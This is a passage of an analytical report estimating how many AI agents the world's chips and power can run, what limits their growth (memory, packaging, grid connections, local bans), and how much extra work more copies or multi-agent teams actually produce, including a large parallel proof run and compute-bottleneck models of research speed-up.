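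The last two rows assume that agents write all the time. With AgentX's typical pauses for tools, the figures in those rows would fall by about a quarter. The bottom row also uses GPT-5's token counts, and newer models may need more or fewer tokens for the same task.

Some estimates instead multiply the number of agents by their speed. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) starts with 6.8 million "digital employees" and estimates that they match the output of 68 to 680 million people, because they write documents and code 10 to 100 times as fast. The same article notes that this advantage disappears when agents have to use ordinary desktop software. Writing fast saves little time there because the agent has to wait for menus to load. On OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often as people (72.7% against 72.4%), but agents take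 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

These conversions apply only to work that agents can do. Epoch AI limits its figure of 7 million to tasks that AI systems can already perform. It notes that people can do many other tasks that the models of 2025 could not, however much computing they used.

Failed attempts lower the figures further. If agents succeeded half the time and failures used as many tokens as successes, the 16 to 900 million in the bottom row would become 8 to 450 million. Someone would also have to check the work. Finished work is a better measure than running hours of how many people agents could replace.

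### What the totals leave out

AI companies use many of their chips for training and research. Epoch AI estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's computing power went to running models in 2025. For the leading company in 2027, Dean expects 35% to go to research experiments, 20% to generating training data, and only 5 to 10% to running the AI systems that do research. Other companies use many chips for different tasks, such as recommending videos or choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

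Even the chips that run agents are not always busy. If 44% of the chips ran agents and were half used on average, the estimate of 30 to 170 million frontier agents would fall to about 7 to 37 million. Li and Bye make a similar allowance in their revenue estimate, which assumes that 20% of the computing power serves paying customers.

Leaving out older chips changes the total much less. By October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, according to a company disclosure cited by Epoch AI. Even if all of them were H200s running 1.4 DeepSeek agents each, they would add only 5.6 million agents to the 1.9 billion.

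Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs) to run their tools, and the totals assume there are enough of them. According to BOCOM International's report, AMD and Intel executives have cited a claim that data centres may move from one CPU per eight GPUs to one per GPU. At one CPU per eight GPUs, each CPU would have to support 460 DeepSeek agents, but only 7 to 41 frontier agents. If agents spend a quarter of their time on tool calls, as in AgentX, the 460 DeepSeek agents would have about 115 tools running at once. One CPU might handle that many web searches, but not 115 large software builds. For coding work, a shortage of CPUs could therefore limit DeepSeek agents well before it limits frontier ones.

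## How fast can the number of agents grow?

A company with idle chips can add thousands of agents within minutes. Once all its chips are busy, it has to take chips from other work or wait for new ones, which need a building and a power supply that can take years to arrange.

### From seconds to years

If the chips already hold the model, a new agent waits only for the server to process its input. In the MLPerf results for Vera Rubin, the 90th-percentile wait was 0.2 to 9 seconds, depending on the load.

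Idle chips that don't hold the model have to load its weights before they can run it. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 GB200 chips, each with its own 200-gigabit-per-second link to the general network. One of these links could deliver Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of weights in 20 seconds. The 10-gigabit link in the earlier example would take nearly seven minutes. Starting the serving software adds some time to both.

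Moving chips from other work takes longer. Meta can switch its cluster between training and inference within hours, but a company that rents chips may have to wait weeks for another customer's contract to end. Reallocation can still produce very fast growth for a while. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Chip production can't grow that fast, so the growth in use has to slow once the researchers have taken the capacity that others can spare.

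OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025. If half of that capacity sat idle on average, reallocating every chip to run agents around the clock would multiply their number by at most 1 ÷ (0.44 × 0.5), or about 4.5. The company could make this gain only once, and it would have to stop all training and research.

Beyond that, growth depends on construction. Epoch AI puts the build time of a gigawatt-scale data centre at 2.1 years. Smaller sites can be faster. The first 120 megawatts of a wind-powered campus in Inner Mongolia took less than a year to build and cost about a fifth as much as in the United States, according to a summary of SemiAnalysis's visit to the site (Linford, 2026, *China built an AI campus's first phase at a fifth of US cost*). In parts of Europe, the slowest step is connecting to the grid. *From Chips to Grids* (Nowicka, 2026) reports average waits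 of 7 to 10 years in Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and up to 13 years in the most congested markets.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Start an instance of a model that is already on the chips | 0.2 to 9 seconds |
| Load a model onto idle chips | 20 seconds to 7 minutes |
| Move chips from other work | Hours to weeks |
| Build the first 120 megawatts in Inner Mongolia | Under a year |
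| Build a gigawatt data centre | About 2 years |
| Get a grid connection in Europe's main hubs | 7 to 10 years |

### Hardware times agents per unit of hardware

Over a year or more, the number of agents that can run is the amount of hardware, H, times the number of agents each unit of hardware supports, a. The growth factors multiply in the same way:

**growth in agents = growth in H × growth in a**

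Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives recent values for two of the three terms. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity, measured in eight-bit operations per second, grew 2.6-fold, so the number of agents per unit of computing capacity grew about 1.8-fold (4.6 ÷ 2.6). At these rates, capacity for agents doubles about every five and a half months and computing capacity about every nine.

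The 2.6-fold growth is in the total stock of chips, but the flow of new chips has grown at nearly the same rate. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Emberson's higher figure for the stock, 3.3-fold a year, covers the period since 2022 and so includes the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further, but Stewart notes that the apparent slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

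If sales grew at a steady 2.5-fold a year, 60% of all the computing power ever sold would be less than a year old. Even if factories then stopped expanding and sales stayed at their current level, the total stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second.

Computing power grows as companies add more chips and as the chips get faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. The average chip was also about 20% faster, so the total computing power shipped doubled from one quarter to the next.

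Chip sales also overstate how many agents can run, because chips take time to get from the factory into a working data centre. A constant delay lowers the number of agents that can run but doesn't change how fast that number grows. If installation took six months, for example, only 63% of the computing power delivered so far would be running. If the delay got longer because sites weren't ready, the number of agents would grow more slowly than chip sales.

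### The Inference Performance Index

Analysts usually compare hardware in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the unit on peak eight-bit operations per second, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because chips with the same peak rating can perform differently in use.

A chip's rated computing power can greatly understate how many agents it can run. By this measure, a GB300 equals 2.5 H200s, but in AA-AgentPerf it ran about 41 times as many agents as an H200, or 16 times as many per unit of rated computing power. Much of that lead comes from the GB300's memory and its fast links to other chips, which the rating doesn't include.

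Li's Inference Performance Index scores each type of chip on its arithmetic, memory and communication with other chips, the three things that limit a step of inference. Li combines these scores with Epoch AI's data on chip sales to calculate the world's total capacity and its growth. The index grows faster than the operation count because newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. The worldwide gain of 1.8-fold is far below the 16-fold difference between an H200 and a GB300, partly because many chips in the earlier year's stock were already of the newer kind.

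An earlier estimate was lower. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's total arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and its total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. Each step takes as long as the slower of the two, so the slower-growing one eventually limits growth, and Epoch AI projected 3.4-fold growth a year for both short and long contexts. The November figure of 4.6 is higher than either component. The November index also includes links between chips, which may explain some of the difference, and the two estimates cover different sets of chips. A range of 3.4 to 4.6 is a fair summary of recent yearly growth, which means doubling every five and a half to seven months.

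Both estimates measure hardware, so they assume that each agent keeps needing the same amount of it. Better serving software adds to the growth in agents, while larger models and longer contexts reduce it. A 16-fold longer context, for example, made a Kimi K2.6 instance 40 times as expensive. If capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year but the average agent needed twice as much by the end of it, the number of agents would grow only 2.3-fold.

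Demand seems to be growing faster than either estimate. The number of tokens Google processes rose about tenfold in a year, and so did one estimate for all providers. Epoch AI estimated worldwide demand in May at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, and the capacity of the GB200s and GB300s sold by then at 500 million to 20 billion. These ranges overlap too much to show whether demand had exceeded supply. But if the ratio of demand to supply doubles or triples each year, supply would soon become the limit, at least for long-context work.

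### The chain from memory to local consent

Each new agent needs a share of an accelerator, and it takes several industries to supply and run that accelerator. Each industry can expand, but some need months to do so and others need many years.

The first limit is **high-bandwidth memory**, which is made of stacked memory chips and which accelerators can't ship without. Li and Bye base their population estimate through 2027 on this limit. The GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so the whole stock was equivalent to around 8.5 million of them. The memory shipped in 2026 and 2027 would allow roughly 30 to 36 million more. Li and Bye's totals therefore imply that the stock would grow 4.5- to 5.2-fold in two years, or 2.1- to 2.3-fold a year, somewhat slower than the recent 2.6-fold a year. This assumes that the amount of computing power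 per gigabyte of memory stays constant.

**Advanced packaging** joins the memory stacks to the processor on a shared base with thousands of fine connections. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) listed packaging and memory among the shortages holding back data centres, according to an Asianet Newsable article on the agency's *World Energy Outlook*. More packaging capacity can't make up for missing memory, so relieving only one of these shortages would leave the other limiting output.

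**Chip fabrication** depends mostly on TSMC. New factories take years to build, but a chip designer can get more capacity at existing ones by outbidding makers of other products. Broadcom's 65% jump in a single quarter suggests that the chip industry could expand quickly in 2026, though some of Broadcom's extra chips may have used memory or factory time that would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

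The supply of **transformers and turbines** can limit how quickly sites get power. Transformers convert the grid's high voltage to the lower voltages a site can use, and gas turbines can replace the grid for a time. The IEA also included power equipment in its list of shortages. xAI used turbines to avoid a two-year wait for power, but a shortage of turbines makes this harder for the companies that follow.

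**Grid connection** varies most by location. Nowicka describes a de facto moratorium on new data centres in Dublin until 2028 and effective bans on new connections in the Netherlands and Frankfurt until at least 2030. OpenAI paused its British data centre project in April 2026, citing electricity costs and uncertain regulation, and pulled back from its Norwegian investment soon afterwards. Mistral, a French AI company, chose Sweden for a 1.2-billion-euro cluster because electricity there is cheap and mostly low-carbon. Developers can avoid the worst queues by building elsewhere, and the two-year build time for gigawatt sites shows that some do. But the IEA finds that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and expects developers not to build them all.

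**Local opposition** has become a separate obstacle to building data centres in the United States. In the elections of 3 November 2026, voters approved about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centres, according to an unofficial count in *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* (Linford, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, of which the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45% of planned US capacity. That figure is best read as capacity at risk, not capacity lost, because a temporary ban delays a project and developers can move some projects elsewhere.

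State governments may matter more than towns. SemiAnalysis found that 70% of the US capacity planned for 2028 is in 13 states, ten of which elected governors on the same day. Linford (2026), in *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races*, counts nine candidates who wanted to pause new data centres. Because a large site takes about two years to build, most of the capacity due in 2027 was already under construction when people voted. New limits will therefore mainly reduce the capacity that opens from late 2028, unless they also stop work in progress.

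The main limit depends on where the agents will run. Worldwide, the supply of memory will probably limit the number of new accelerators until the end of 2027. A company that already has chips on order may have more trouble finding power for them. Ardestani and colleagues at Meta write that electric power has overtaken the supply of accelerators as the main limit on AI data centres. China can build a powered site within a year but is short of chips. According to Stewart, only about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone there, compared with 72% to the United States.

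### The IEA's projection and the chip forecasts

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year converts these amounts to average power:

| | Terawatt-hours a year | Average gigawatts |
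|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2025 | 485 | 55 |
| All data centres, 2030 | 1,000 | 114 |
| Increase | 515 | 59 |
| AI's share of the increase | 386 | 44 |

The chips in Li and Bye's estimate would need 45 to 84 gigawatts of site capacity, depending on the benchmark and the power allowed per chip. Roughly a tenth of these chips reached customers in 2025, so the IEA's starting point already includes most of that tenth. The rest would need 40 to 75 gigawatts. On average they would use about two thirds of that, or 27 to 50 gigawatts, because chips draw less than their maximum power most of the time.

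The chips due in 2026 and 2027 could use 60% to 115% of the growth in AI's power use that the IEA forecasts up to 2030. The two forecasts are compatible only if AI's power use almost stops growing after 2027. If the power needs of each year's new chips kept doubling, those sold in 2028 would add 36 to 67 gigawatts more, and the IEA's total would be far too low.

A projection based on stated policies estimates the power that current plans and grids would deliver, so it could be too low if governments and companies respond to the shortage. It could also be a better guide than the chip forecasts if many of the chips are left in warehouses or are idle much of the time. Even if AI had used an average of only 10 gigawatts in 2025, adding 44 gigawatts by 2030 would mean growth of 1.4-fold a year, much slower than the growth in chips.

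On the IEA's path, most of the growth in agents would have to come from serving more tokens per watt. Vera Rubin serves about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at moderate speeds. If the average chip in use improved that much every year, 1.4-fold annual growth in power would allow the number of agents to grow 2.8-fold a year. Yearly doubling is optimistic, because old chips stay in use alongside new ones.

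US generating capacity rose by 41 gigawatts in 2024, from 1,189 to 1,230, according to Ardestani and colleagues. If the United States continued to receive 72% of the world's AI computing power, the chips due in 2027 would need 21 to 39 gigawatts of site capacity there. That is half to nearly all of the capacity the country added for all uses in 2024, and some of that added capacity was solar and wind plants, which run at full output only part of the time.

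### More agents from the same connection

An operator with a fixed grid connection can still add agents. One way is power capping, which limits each chip to less than its maximum power so that more chips fit on the site. Suppose p is the power limit of each chip, f(p) its speed at that limit, and g(p) the site power the chip takes up, including its share of processors, fans and networking. A site with a power budget P has room for P ÷ g(p) chips, so its total output is

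**T(p) = P × f(p) ÷ g(p)**

A lower power limit per chip lets a site run more chips but slows each one. If the limit is too low, the site uses too much of its power on overhead. Ardestani and colleagues found that total output peaked when each GB200 was limited to 960 watts, 80% of its 1,200-watt maximum. Lowering the limit slows a chip only slightly at first, because arithmetic speeds up less than proportionally with power and because extra power doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data from another chip.

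Meta's site has 150 megawatts for its 83,000 chips, or about 1.8 kilowatts each. If Meta had run the chips at 1,200 watts with the same overhead, the site would have had enough power for only about 73,000. The power cap therefore lets the site run about 13% more chips, which raises total output as long as each chip loses less than 12% of its speed.

The 80% figure comes from simulations of training. A power cap should slow agents less, because their chips spend much of their time reading memory. In Meta's measurements, the GB200's memory bandwidth stayed the same when the power limit fell from 1,200 to 1,000 watts, then dropped by 15% at 800 watts. An operator serving agents could therefore probably lower the limit to 1,000 watts with almost no loss of speed.

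According to Koparkar, Nvidia's power-management software lets an operator install up to 40% more GPUs within the same power limit by adjusting power across chips, racks and workloads. This is the vendor's best case, and it is about three times the gain Meta gets from the cap alone.

Some of the extra capacity comes from more careful accounting. Meta used to plan for 2.5 megawatts of computing equipment on each main switchboard, the device that receives power from the utility, and now plans for 2.7. Power readings from the racks' power supplies are consistently too high, so Meta's engineers correct them using more accurate sensors further up the line. This frees power that was being reserved unnecessarily. Load is still uneven across a site, so the most heavily loaded line can limit a job that runs across the whole site.

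Better utilisation could yield much more. Nowicka finds that clusters shared by many customers typically use only 30 to 40% of their capacity, and often leave part of their contracted grid connection unused. Raising use from 35% to 70% would double the number of agents without new chips or a larger grid connection. This is easier with one large customer whose workload is steady than with many small ones whose busy hours coincide. Nowicka recommends that European regulators require operators to publish their utilisation and eventually meet minimum targets, because a half-idle cluster can look efficient by the usual measure, which compares a site's total power with the power its computers use.

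Replacing old chips gives the biggest gain, about 27-fold per megawatt from H200s to GB300s in the AA-AgentPerf results. For training, Ardestani and colleagues report a much smaller gain, with a GB200 delivering twice the performance per watt of an H100. Older sites with good connections are therefore valuable even if their chips are out of date, provided that their owners can get new ones.

On-site generation adds to the power available. Gas turbines or a wind farm next to the site can supply electricity before the grid connection is ready.

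Flexible load can help because grids are full for only part of the year. An operator that agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power may get a connection sooner. Pausing completely for 100 hours a year would reduce a site's output by only about 1%. Nowicka proposes requiring a minimum amount of this flexibility from large AI clusters, but argues that sites running models for users are harder to shift than training sites because they have to be close to those users. This objection holds for some services but is weak for agents on long tasks, which can wait until peak demand passes or run on another continent.

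### Whether power will bind

The argument that power will limit the number of agents is mostly that power infrastructure can't be built fast enough. Chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, while generating capacity grows by a few per cent and the wait for a grid connection in some places is a decade. Meta, which buys chips on an enormous scale, already considers power scarcer than chips. Local opposition is also growing, and companies can't quickly get around a ban by spending more.

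The opposing case is that power adds little to the cost of an agent, so operators can afford turbines, remote sites and equipment that other industries can't. Even 75 gigawatts for AI is only about 2% of the world's average electricity generation. Epoch AI expects computing power and data centre size to keep growing through 2030, and has found no significant slowdown in its sales data so far. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

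The sales figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they count chips on delivery, and a power shortage would first appear as a longer wait between delivery and use. The opposing case has stronger evidence in the number of agents a megawatt can support, which has risen so fast that a power shortage would slow growth well before stopping it.

Chip supply probably limits how many agents can run worldwide until about the end of 2027, while power determines where the chips can run and how late some of them start. After that, power is the more likely constraint, especially in the United States and Europe, given the IEA's figures and the new local limits. Investment may run short before chips or power do, since it depends on revenue. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch AI argues that building much faster would take dramatic changes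 in the economy.

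## How much more work do more copies do?

Two agents on unrelated tasks do twice as much work as one, provided there are chips, power and tasks for both. The gain is smaller on a single large job, because some steps can't start until others have finished, and agents that work together spend part of their time telling each other what they have done.

### Steps that have to wait

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run in parallel. The same is true of agents. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n agents can finish the job at most

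**1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n)**

times as fast as one agent. This is Amdahl's law. Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 5% of it, or 5 hours, consists of steps that must follow one another:

| Agents | Hours to finish | Speed-up | Share of time each agent is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 69% |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 19.6 | 2% |

Even an unlimited number of agents would need the 5 hours, so the job can never run more than 20 times as fast. Doubling the team from 100 to 200 agents saves less than half an hour.

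The sequential part often includes waiting for things other than a model, such as a program to compile or a manager to give approval. A faster agent shortens only the steps it does itself. If all 5 hours consist of such steps, an agent five times as fast finishes them in one hour, and the limit rises to 100-fold. In the MLPerf results for Vera Rubin, a request ran about five times as fast on a lightly loaded system as on a full one. An operator could therefore run the sequential steps on a lightly loaded rack and leave the rest to many slower agents.

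The computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. If the sequential part stays at 5 hours while the parallel part includes 95 hours for each agent, 100 agents can do 9,505 hours of work in 100 hours. Adding agents can therefore keep increasing the total work done, even though Amdahl's law limits how soon they can finish a fixed job.

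### Many attempts at the same problem

When agents can't divide a problem, each of them can try to solve all of it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the tenth attempt adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, and the fiftieth adds 0.4. Running attempts in parallel also costs more than running them one after another. Fifty attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success either way, but an operator who runs them in turn and stops at the first success needs only 18.5 on average. Running all fifty at once gives a quicker answer but uses about 31 more attempts on average.

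Copies of one model are rarely independent, because they share the same weights and so the same gaps in knowledge. Random choices during writing make the attempts differ, but a problem that is beyond the model stays beyond all its copies. The table compares two sets of problems on which a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average:

| Attempts | Solved, if every problem has a 5% chance | Solved, if half have a 10% chance and half have none |
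|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Real results look more like the last column. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let a DeepSeek coding model try to fix each of a set of real software bugs up to 250 times. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every bug had had a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, ten attempts would have fixed 82%.

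These figures count a fault as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. Without such tests, someone has to pick the right answer out of 250, and an unreliable check limits what the extra attempts are worth. Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and also a share f of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted answer is correct is

**p ÷ (p + f × (1 − p))**

If p and f are both 5%, only 51% of accepted answers are correct. On a harder problem, where p is 1% and f is still 5%, only 17% are correct. Running more copies produces an accepted answer sooner but doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

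Majority voting works without checking the answers, but it picks the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. If 40% of attempts are correct and the errors are scattered, a large vote gives the correct answer. If the other 60% all make the same mistake, a vote among a thousand copies is almost always wrong, while a single copy is right 40% of the time. Brown and colleagues found that voting and automatic scoring stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

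A good check can also make a search much smaller. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare IBM's Deep Blue, which examined over 100 million chess positions a second, with DeepMind's AlphaGo. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. It reached superhuman strength at Go, which is more complex than chess, while examining orders of magnitude fewer positions.

### Teams on equal budgets

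Agents can also divide a job and exchange results. A team that uses four times as many tokens as a single agent might do better for that reason alone, so a fair comparison gives both the same amount of computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations in all. They gave the single agent extra rounds of work to make up for having no teammates.

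The teams had up to four agents and worked in one of four ways. In independent teams, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned the work and checked it. Agents in decentralised teams debated with each other, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with some direct exchange. The table shows how the best and worst kinds of team changed the score of a single agent:

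| Task | One agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. Planning in Minecraft suited them poorly. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although only the crafting needed doing, and used up its budget on messages.

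Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to lower the score once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold is rough, since the best team still gained a little on workplace tasks, where one agent scored 63%, and centralised teams did much worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where one agent scored 34%. The pattern also arises partly because high scores have less room to improve. A score of 63%, for example, can't rise by more than 59% in relative terms. How well a task divides into parts seems a better guide, since financial analysis and planning had similar complexity scores but opposite results.

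Independent teams had the lowest average score, 37%, compared with 47% for single agents. This doesn't contradict the formula for repeated attempts, which assumes that someone picks out the successful attempt. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold and centralised teams 4-fold, but those figures estimate the extra work that errors caused. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3.

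*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) criticises how the experiment matched budgets. Kim and colleagues equalised the maximum number of steps and the average number of reasoning tokens, but apparently set no token limit for each run. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns and single agents 7.2. If the lack of a limit favoured either side, it probably favoured the teams, so it doesn't explain why they lost.

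Later comparisons with matched budgets mostly favour single agents too. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested three families of models on questions that require chaining several facts together. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, one agent did at least as well as a team. The paper's explanation is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that when one agent passes a summary to another, the summary can lose information about the original but can't add any.

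Debate does poorly even against simple voting. *PACE* (2026), which tries to separate the effects of more agents, more samples and more thinking, reviews several such experiments. Ferreira and colleagues ran 23 models 5,500 times and found that debate often tied with majority voting or did worse when both generated the same amount of text. Nguyen and colleagues found that voting matched or beat debate in 93% of their settings. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents seeking a consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as one agent correcting itself, and were no more accurate.

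Larger teams also have more people to keep informed, as Fred Brooks argued about programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). A team of eight has 28 pairs of workers, and a team of 100 has 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the number of agents building an application and found that tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. However, tokens per agent don't measure how much the team gets done.

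These experiments cover small teams and tasks that one agent can finish. They show that dividing a fixed budget among more agents usually doesn't help, but they provide much less evidence about jobs too large for any single agent to finish in a useful time.

### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The strongest case for running many copies is a proof that OpenAI published in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* proves that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without bound in a finite time.

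About 10,000 agents worked at once, and the proof came 88 hours after the first of them started. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or 100 years of work for one agent. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 41 tokens per second each. That is an ordinary speed for an agent, so the token count is consistent with the agent-hours. The true number of agent-hours may be lower, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the run.

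Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". There are several ways to narrow this down:

| Basis | Cost |
|---|---|
| 880,000 agent-hours at the $1.30 to $2.60 estimated earlier for a frontier agent's hardware | $1.1–2.3 million |
| 130 billion output tokens at $50 per million | $6.5 million |
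| 130 billion output tokens at $75 per million | $9.8 million |

The $50 is OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra, and the $75 is the long-context price in AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI used a more capable internal model, whose running cost is unknown. Both prices also exclude input tokens. At AWS's rate for cached input, every trillion tokens the agents reread would add $1 million.

A range of $1 million to $10 million is therefore reasonable for the Navier–Stokes run, though it could be too low, mainly because of the cost of input tokens. The whole effort, which included other problems, took about 300 billion output tokens. Willison (2026) prices these at $15 million, which is a fairer estimate of what such a result costs because nobody knew in advance which problem would be solved.

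The problem was easy to divide. Its official statement has four versions. Proving either of two would show that flows stay smooth, and proving either of the other two would disprove it. OpenAI gave the two sides to separate groups of agents and encouraged groups to try different approaches. After a while, it used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The agents communicated sparingly, sending 2.7 million messages in total, or about 270 per agent at a rate of three an hour. Ten thousand agents form 50 million pairs, so the great majority of pairs can't have exchanged any direct messages.

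The result was also easy to check. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. Only one attempt had to succeed, and mathematicians didn't have to read thousands of candidates to find it. By Amdahl's law, the 17 hours of translation limit the gain from adding more agents. Even if they had cut the search time to zero, the total would have fallen only about sixfold, from 105 hours to 17, unless the agents could divide the translation as well.

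Nobody knows how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary, because OpenAI didn't repeat the run with fewer. The agents also benefited from an improved model, which OpenAI switched them to partway through, and from seeing a solution to a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents had found that solution in about 50 hours, or some 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the larger run's total.

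The effort began after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumour came from work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem after using AI tools for almost a year. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI took its direction from their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. Either way, a rumour of success makes it less risky to put thousands of agents on one problem.

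### More researchers or more experiments?

Mathematics requires little besides reasoning and a way to check it, but AI research also requires experiments, in which researchers train models to find out whether an idea works. If a laboratory could run a million agents as AI researchers, they might soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas on. How much this would slow them depends on how well they can substitute thinking for experiments, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running them on a smaller scale.

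Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In their standard model, the speed of progress relative to today is

**(α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

K is the computing available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both as multiples of today's, and α is the weight of computing. When σ is below 1, progress has a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift. The table keeps K at today's level and sets α to one half:

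| σ | Speed with 100 times the labour | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited number of AI researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Tom Davidson disputes the comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, in which case the shortage of computing would matter little at first and a great deal later.

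Davidson argues that the factory estimates are weak evidence about a millionfold increase in the ratio of labour to capital, because they come from cases where that ratio only about doubled. Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer of these experiments, as training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is his best argument, because it rests on evidence from AI rather than from factories.

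He also argues that AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. That may be true, but those gains would come from better models rather than more copies. He concludes that there is a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could raise effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra chips, at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

The ceilings depend heavily on α, which Davidson assumes to be one half. In this model, α should equal computing's share of research spending. By one estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would make α two thirds. The ceiling then falls from 5.7 to 2.8 at a σ of 0.71, and from 32 to 7.6 at 0.83. AI researchers also run on chips that could have run experiments, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't add copies without giving up some experiments, unless each copy comes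 to need less computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the laboratories responded by buying far more computing per employee, that would suggest computing and employees are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which means there is no ceiling.

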